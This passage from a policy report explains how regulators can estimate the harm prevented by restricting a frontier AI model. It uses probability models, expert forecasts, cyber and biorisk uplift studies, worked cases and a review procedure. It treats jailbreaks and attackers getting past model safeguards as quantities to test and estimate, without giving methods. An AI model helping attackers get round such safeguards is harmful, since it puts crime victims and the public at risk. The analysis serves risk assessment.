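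They then split the chance of success into steps. If the attacker has to complete every step, they multiply the chances. If he has alternatives, they work out the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose he can get into a company through a phishing email (a 30% chance) or a software flaw (20%). His chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If he must then spread through the network (50%) and steal the data (80%), his overall chance is 0.44 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 18%.

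The modellers first use incident records to estimate these figures for attackers who make little or no use of AI, and a specialist checks the estimates. To test whether such checks catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

Estimating AI's effect is harder. The modellers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five, from easy to hard. For each task, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably do that task but nothing harder, and estimate an attacker's chance of completing a given step with its help. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers, then revise them.

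Finally, a computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which produces a range of results instead of a single figure. In each of many runs, it picks a random value for every input from one expert's ranges and calculates the harm. Using one expert per run means that if an expert is pessimistic about several steps, the same run reflects that pessimism at every one of them.

To assess a restriction, a regulator could run the calculation once with the restricted model's benchmark score and once with the best open-weight model's, then subtract one result from the other.

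### What the cyber models found

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. They estimated that the best AI of autumn 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine, with the largest increase in phishing. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none dominated across the scenarios.

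The estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. They fell partly because of a belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because the estimates with AI had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attackers less dangerous.

Nine human experts assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, and each had to make about 50 estimates and then revise them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight scenarios by playing five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, which it also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these quantities together,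 the two estimates of the total increase in harm could differ by more than a factor of ten.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders didn't respond, so a regulator would have to account for b, the fraction of attackers who get past the safeguards, and for the effect of better defences.

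A later estimate shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) considered the cybercrime damage that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. They began with global damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, a figure from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, 2026). They divided this among ten kinds of attack and estimated how much AI would add to each. For ransomware against large companies, for example, they assumed that AI would add 5,000 attempts a year and that 60% would succeed. At $4 million per successful attack, that adds $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds, they estimated that public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year compared with no AI.

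Their figures allow a rough correction for substitutes. The same calculation gives $49.9 billion for a model that never completes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. No open-weight model had completed it in April 2026, so Mythos Preview added only about $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. In July, Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, which lowers the difference to $15 billion. Anterola and colleagues also guess that filters would leave skilled criminals with 55% of the access they would otherwise have, which reduces the difference further, to about $8 billion.

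The correction assumes that open-weight models are as useful as Mythos Preview for phishing and other simple crimes, which is plausible because those crimes don't need the best model. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative, so $8 billion is no more reliable than $67.9 billion. But the headline figure is about eight times the one relevant to a restriction.

### From benchmark score to real-world success

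The weakest part of all these models is the link between what an AI model does in a test and what attackers achieve with it. Anterola and colleagues estimated the same probability in two ways and got results that differed sevenfold. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, which suggests a 60% chance of success, while multiplying expert estimates for each step of a ransomware attack gives 8.4%.

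Part of the gap arises because the simulation gives the model a foothold inside the network, while the ransomware attacker has to break in first. But leaving out that step raises the second estimate only to 14%. The simulation also has no defenders watching, and the expert figures come from a somewhat different kind of attack. Anterola and colleagues leave the disagreement unresolved and use the 60%.

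Using the lower figure would reduce their total only modestly, from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing, business email fraud and other common crimes, for which the researchers assumed the success rates. This estimate doesn't depend mainly on the capability that led to the restriction, and a regulator should check whether other estimates do.

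Few studies have compared experts' predictions of uplift with a measured result. In the best comparison, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial before the results were in. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only web search. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. A regulator who had put these forecasts into the harm formula would have badly overestimated the uplift.

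The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the closest, at 16%. The groups of forecasters were too small to establish that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology, but the result is a good reason to include both kinds of expert and to score them on questions with known answers.

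Insurance claims offer a rough check on the models. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), by the cyber insurer Resilience, reports that the biggest AI attacks of the first half of the year caused none of the company's claims, while AI made phishing and similar tricks much more effective. This fits the models, in which phishing is prominent, but the report covers only Resilience's customers.

National totals can't settle the question either. An extra $1 billion of harm is 0.2% of Lukosiute's $500 billion estimate, which is too small to detect when the estimate could be wrong by hundreds of billions.

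### A worked cyber case

This invented case shows how a regulator could do the calculation. A criminal group tries to break into companies 200 times a month. In 40 of these attempts (20%), the group would use the restricted model if it could. An attempt succeeds 6% of the time with that model, 3% with the best open-weight model and 1% with no AI. Each success costs the victim $2 million. The open-weight models improve steadily and match the restricted model after six months.

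At the start, the restriction lowers the attackers' chance of success by 3 percentage points. By the end it makes no difference, so the average over the six months is 1.5 points:

40 attempts × 6 months × 1.5% = 3.6 incidents prevented, or $7.2 million

An assessor who ignored the open-weight model would compare 6% with 1% for the whole period:

40 attempts × 6 months × 5% = 12 incidents prevented, or $24 million

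The second answer is more than three times too high. Part of the error comes from using the wrong baseline on the first day, when the true gap was 3 points, not 5. The rest comes from treating the gap as fixed.

The $7.2 million estimate also assumes that the model would otherwise have been available without effective safeguards, and that the attacks are prevented, not just delayed. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

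| Input | Worked case | Range tried | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until open-weight models catch up | 6 months | 4 to 8 months | $4.8 million to $9.6 million |
| Success with the open-weight model at the start | 3% | 5% to 2% | $2.4 million to $9.6 million |
| Share of attempts that would use the restricted model | 20% | 5% to 40% | $1.8 million to $14.4 million |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | 100% | 10% to 100% | $0.7 million to $7.2 million |
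| Share of prevented attacks that never happen later | 100% | 0% to 100% | $0 to $7.2 million |

Most of these inputs are multiplied together, so halving the lag has the same effect as halving the share of attackers who use the model. Most of the uncertainty in the result therefore comes from the inputs a regulator knows least about. The lag is the best measured, and its plausible range changes the result only by a factor of two. Nobody has good figures for the share of attackers who would use a particular model, and estimates of how many get past the safeguards could easily differ tenfold. A regulator who already has a reasonable estimate of the lag would learn more by testing the safeguards than by measuring the lag again.

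The last row depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws during their head start. If vetted defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed about 47% after six months. If attackers later exploit all the rest, the restriction prevents about $3.4 million of harm. At a fixing rate of 2% a month, it prevents only $0.8 million.

The answer can even be negative if the restriction shuts out defenders too. Suppose that, with the model freely available, defenders would have used it to cut the attackers' success rate from 6% to 4%. Under the restriction they can't, and attackers with the improving open-weight model succeed 4.5% of the time on average. The restriction then causes 1.2 extra incidents, at a cost of $2.4 million. (This assumes that defenders gain nothing from the open-weight model, so it is a pessimistic case.)

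Several inputs will be wrong at once, and a simulation shows how the errors combine. Suppose the number of attempts, the lag and the starting gap could each be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the share of users by a factor of 2 and the loss per attack by a factor of 3. If every error pushed the estimate in the same direction, it could be as low as $0.4 million or as high as $146 million, but that is very unlikely if the errors are independent. Treating each input's range as a 90% range on a logarithmic scale gives a combined 90% range of about $1.6 million to $32 million.

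The average of that distribution is about $10.8 million, 50% higher than the middle estimate of $7.2 million, because values far above the middle estimate raise the average more than values far below it reduce it. A regulator comparing harm prevented with the cost of a restriction should use the average and publish the range beside it.

### When the harm is rare and enormous

This approach works for crimes that happen hundreds of times a year, because a regulator can compare the estimates with real losses and correct them. It works much worse when nearly all the expected harm comes from one event that may never happen. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately, since experts who estimate an average tend to leave out the rare disasters that dominate it.

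Some cyberattacks are like this. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey of a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters about programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. When they supposed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the exploits such a worm needs, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Adding up the harm from ordinary cybercrime would miss most of that risk.

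The figures for biology are even more uncertain. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, that chance would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further precautions, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

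The 90% range is 0.15% to 13% for the 1.0% estimate and 1,200 to 305,000 for the deaths. The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In about 99 years out of 100 there would be no such epidemic, and in the other year millions of people could die.

Other forecasts vary as widely. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Parry and colleagues' panel also gave a median of 0.3% for a similar event in 2028, but a quarter of the panel said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

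The panel's members lowered their median forecast to 0.2% after learning that the laboratory trial had found no significant uplift. They raised it to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI raised novices' success from 5% to 25%. They expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only roughly double the risk of an outbreak, so a regulator shouldn't multiply the risk by a trial's uplift ratio.

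Regulators won't be able to correct these estimates quickly from experience. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 93% if the true risk is 0.7% a year and 90% if it is 1.0%, so a regulator who saw ten such years would learn almost nothing about which figure is right.

A better question is whether the restriction reduces the risk by enough to justify its cost. Suppose, in another invented case, that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic is 1.0% if the restricted model is available and 0.7% if only the best open-weight model is, and that the open-weight model catches up steadily over six months. The restriction then lowers the chance by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300, and prevents $750 million of expected harm. If the gap between the models could be ten times smaller or larger, the estimate ranges from $75 million to $7.5 billion.

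If the restriction costs honest users $500 million, it has to lower the risk by at least 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000, to be worth it on average. Experts may find it easier to judge whether the reduction exceeds that threshold than to agree on an exact figure. When the range of estimates includes the threshold, as it does here, the regulator has to decide how much cost to accept for protection against the worst cases.

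Another option is to set a limit on the risk in advance. As Murray and colleagues note, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test parts and count failures, and nobody can do the same for biological attacks.

Anterola and colleagues propose a limit that allows for this uncertainty. A model would cross it if the 90th percentile of simulated results exceeded a chosen level, such as a doubling of an attacker's chance of success. They would count only uplift at the steps that hold attackers back most, because help with an already easy step hardly changes the outcome. But they conclude that regulators can't apply the limit yet, because nobody has published suitable estimates for those steps.

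### A procedure for regulators

A regulator will rarely have time for a full study before deciding whether to restrict a model. It can still make a rough estimate within days and improve it while a temporary restriction is in force. The table lists the data to request.

| What the regulator needs to know | Data to request | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts and loss per attack | Incident reports, insurance claims, ransom payments | Police, insurers, security companies |
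| Share of attackers who would use the model | Accounts banned or flagged for misuse, and what their owners did next | The developer, its rivals, companies that host open-weight models |
| Success with the restricted model and its substitutes | Full records of tests on both, including failures and the number of attempts | The developer, government testers |
| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | Jailbreak tests, stolen accounts, leaks from vetted partners | The developer, outside testers |
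| Defenders' progress | Flaws found, fixed and updated on users' machines | Vetted partners, software makers |
| Cost to honest users | Delayed investigations, blocked research, lost business | Customers, hospitals, universities |

The regulator can then proceed as follows.

1. **Name the harm and the attackers.** State which attacks the restriction should prevent and who would carry them out. Estimate ordinary crime and rare catastrophes separately.
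2. **Fix the baseline date.** Use the day the restriction takes effect, and list the closed and open-weight models that each group of attackers could use on that day. Murray and colleagues advise recording the best open and closed models together, because both affect the attacks that follow. Keep a fixed baseline from before modern AI as well, to show how far the total risk has risen.
3. **Test the restricted model and its best substitutes on the same tasks.** Remove the open-weight model's refusals first, and test the restricted model with and without its safeguards. If both models score near the maximum, find a harder test.
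4. **Ask experts for ranges.** Include security or biology specialists, people who know the attackers and people with a good forecasting record. Have them predict the results of trials or tests that are still under way, and give more weight to those who do well.
5. **Publish the estimate.** Give the average, the range, and the inputs that affect it most, and set the cost to honest users and defenders beside it. Keep operational details of attacks confidential.
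6. **Set an expiry date.** For cyber, two months is a reasonable interval between reviews when open-weight models are four to eight months behind. The regulator should also repeat the tests within days whenever a much better open-weight model or a serious new jailbreak appears. For biology, a six-month interval would leave time for new trials, with the same extra tests in between.

The restriction should end on its expiry date unless the regulator renews it with a new estimate. Otherwise it could remain in force long after the substitutes have caught up, because nobody is responsible for checking.

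A regulator should often lift a restriction before an open-weight model fully catches up. In the worked cyber case, the restriction prevents $2.4 million of harm a month at first, and this falls by $0.4 million each month. If the restriction costs honest users and defenders $1 million a month, it stops being worthwhile after three and a half months. Keeping it until the end of the sixth month would prevent another $1.25 million of harm at a cost of $2.5 million.

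The developer can also bring that date forward by improving its safeguards. In the same case, a public version whose safeguards stop three in four attackers would cause at most $0.6 million of extra harm a month. The regulator could allow that version at once and limit the unprotected model to vetted users. It should base this decision on outside tests, because overestimating the safeguards would make the release look safer than it is.

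For a possible catastrophe, the regulator should keep the restriction until the upper end of the estimated risk is below its limit, or until the restriction no longer meaningfully reduces that risk. A lack of attacks is not enough reason to lift it. If an open-weight model has caught up, restricting the closed model does little good even when the danger remains high, and the regulator should put its effort into DNA screening, outbreak monitoring and other defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

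The regulator can lift a restriction on a closed model somewhat earlier than one on the release of open weights, because it can reimpose the closed-model restriction if new evidence appears. Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious limits for open-weight releases for the same reason. They also recommend considering who might misuse a model, where people will run it and how well society could cope, and continuing the analysis after release.
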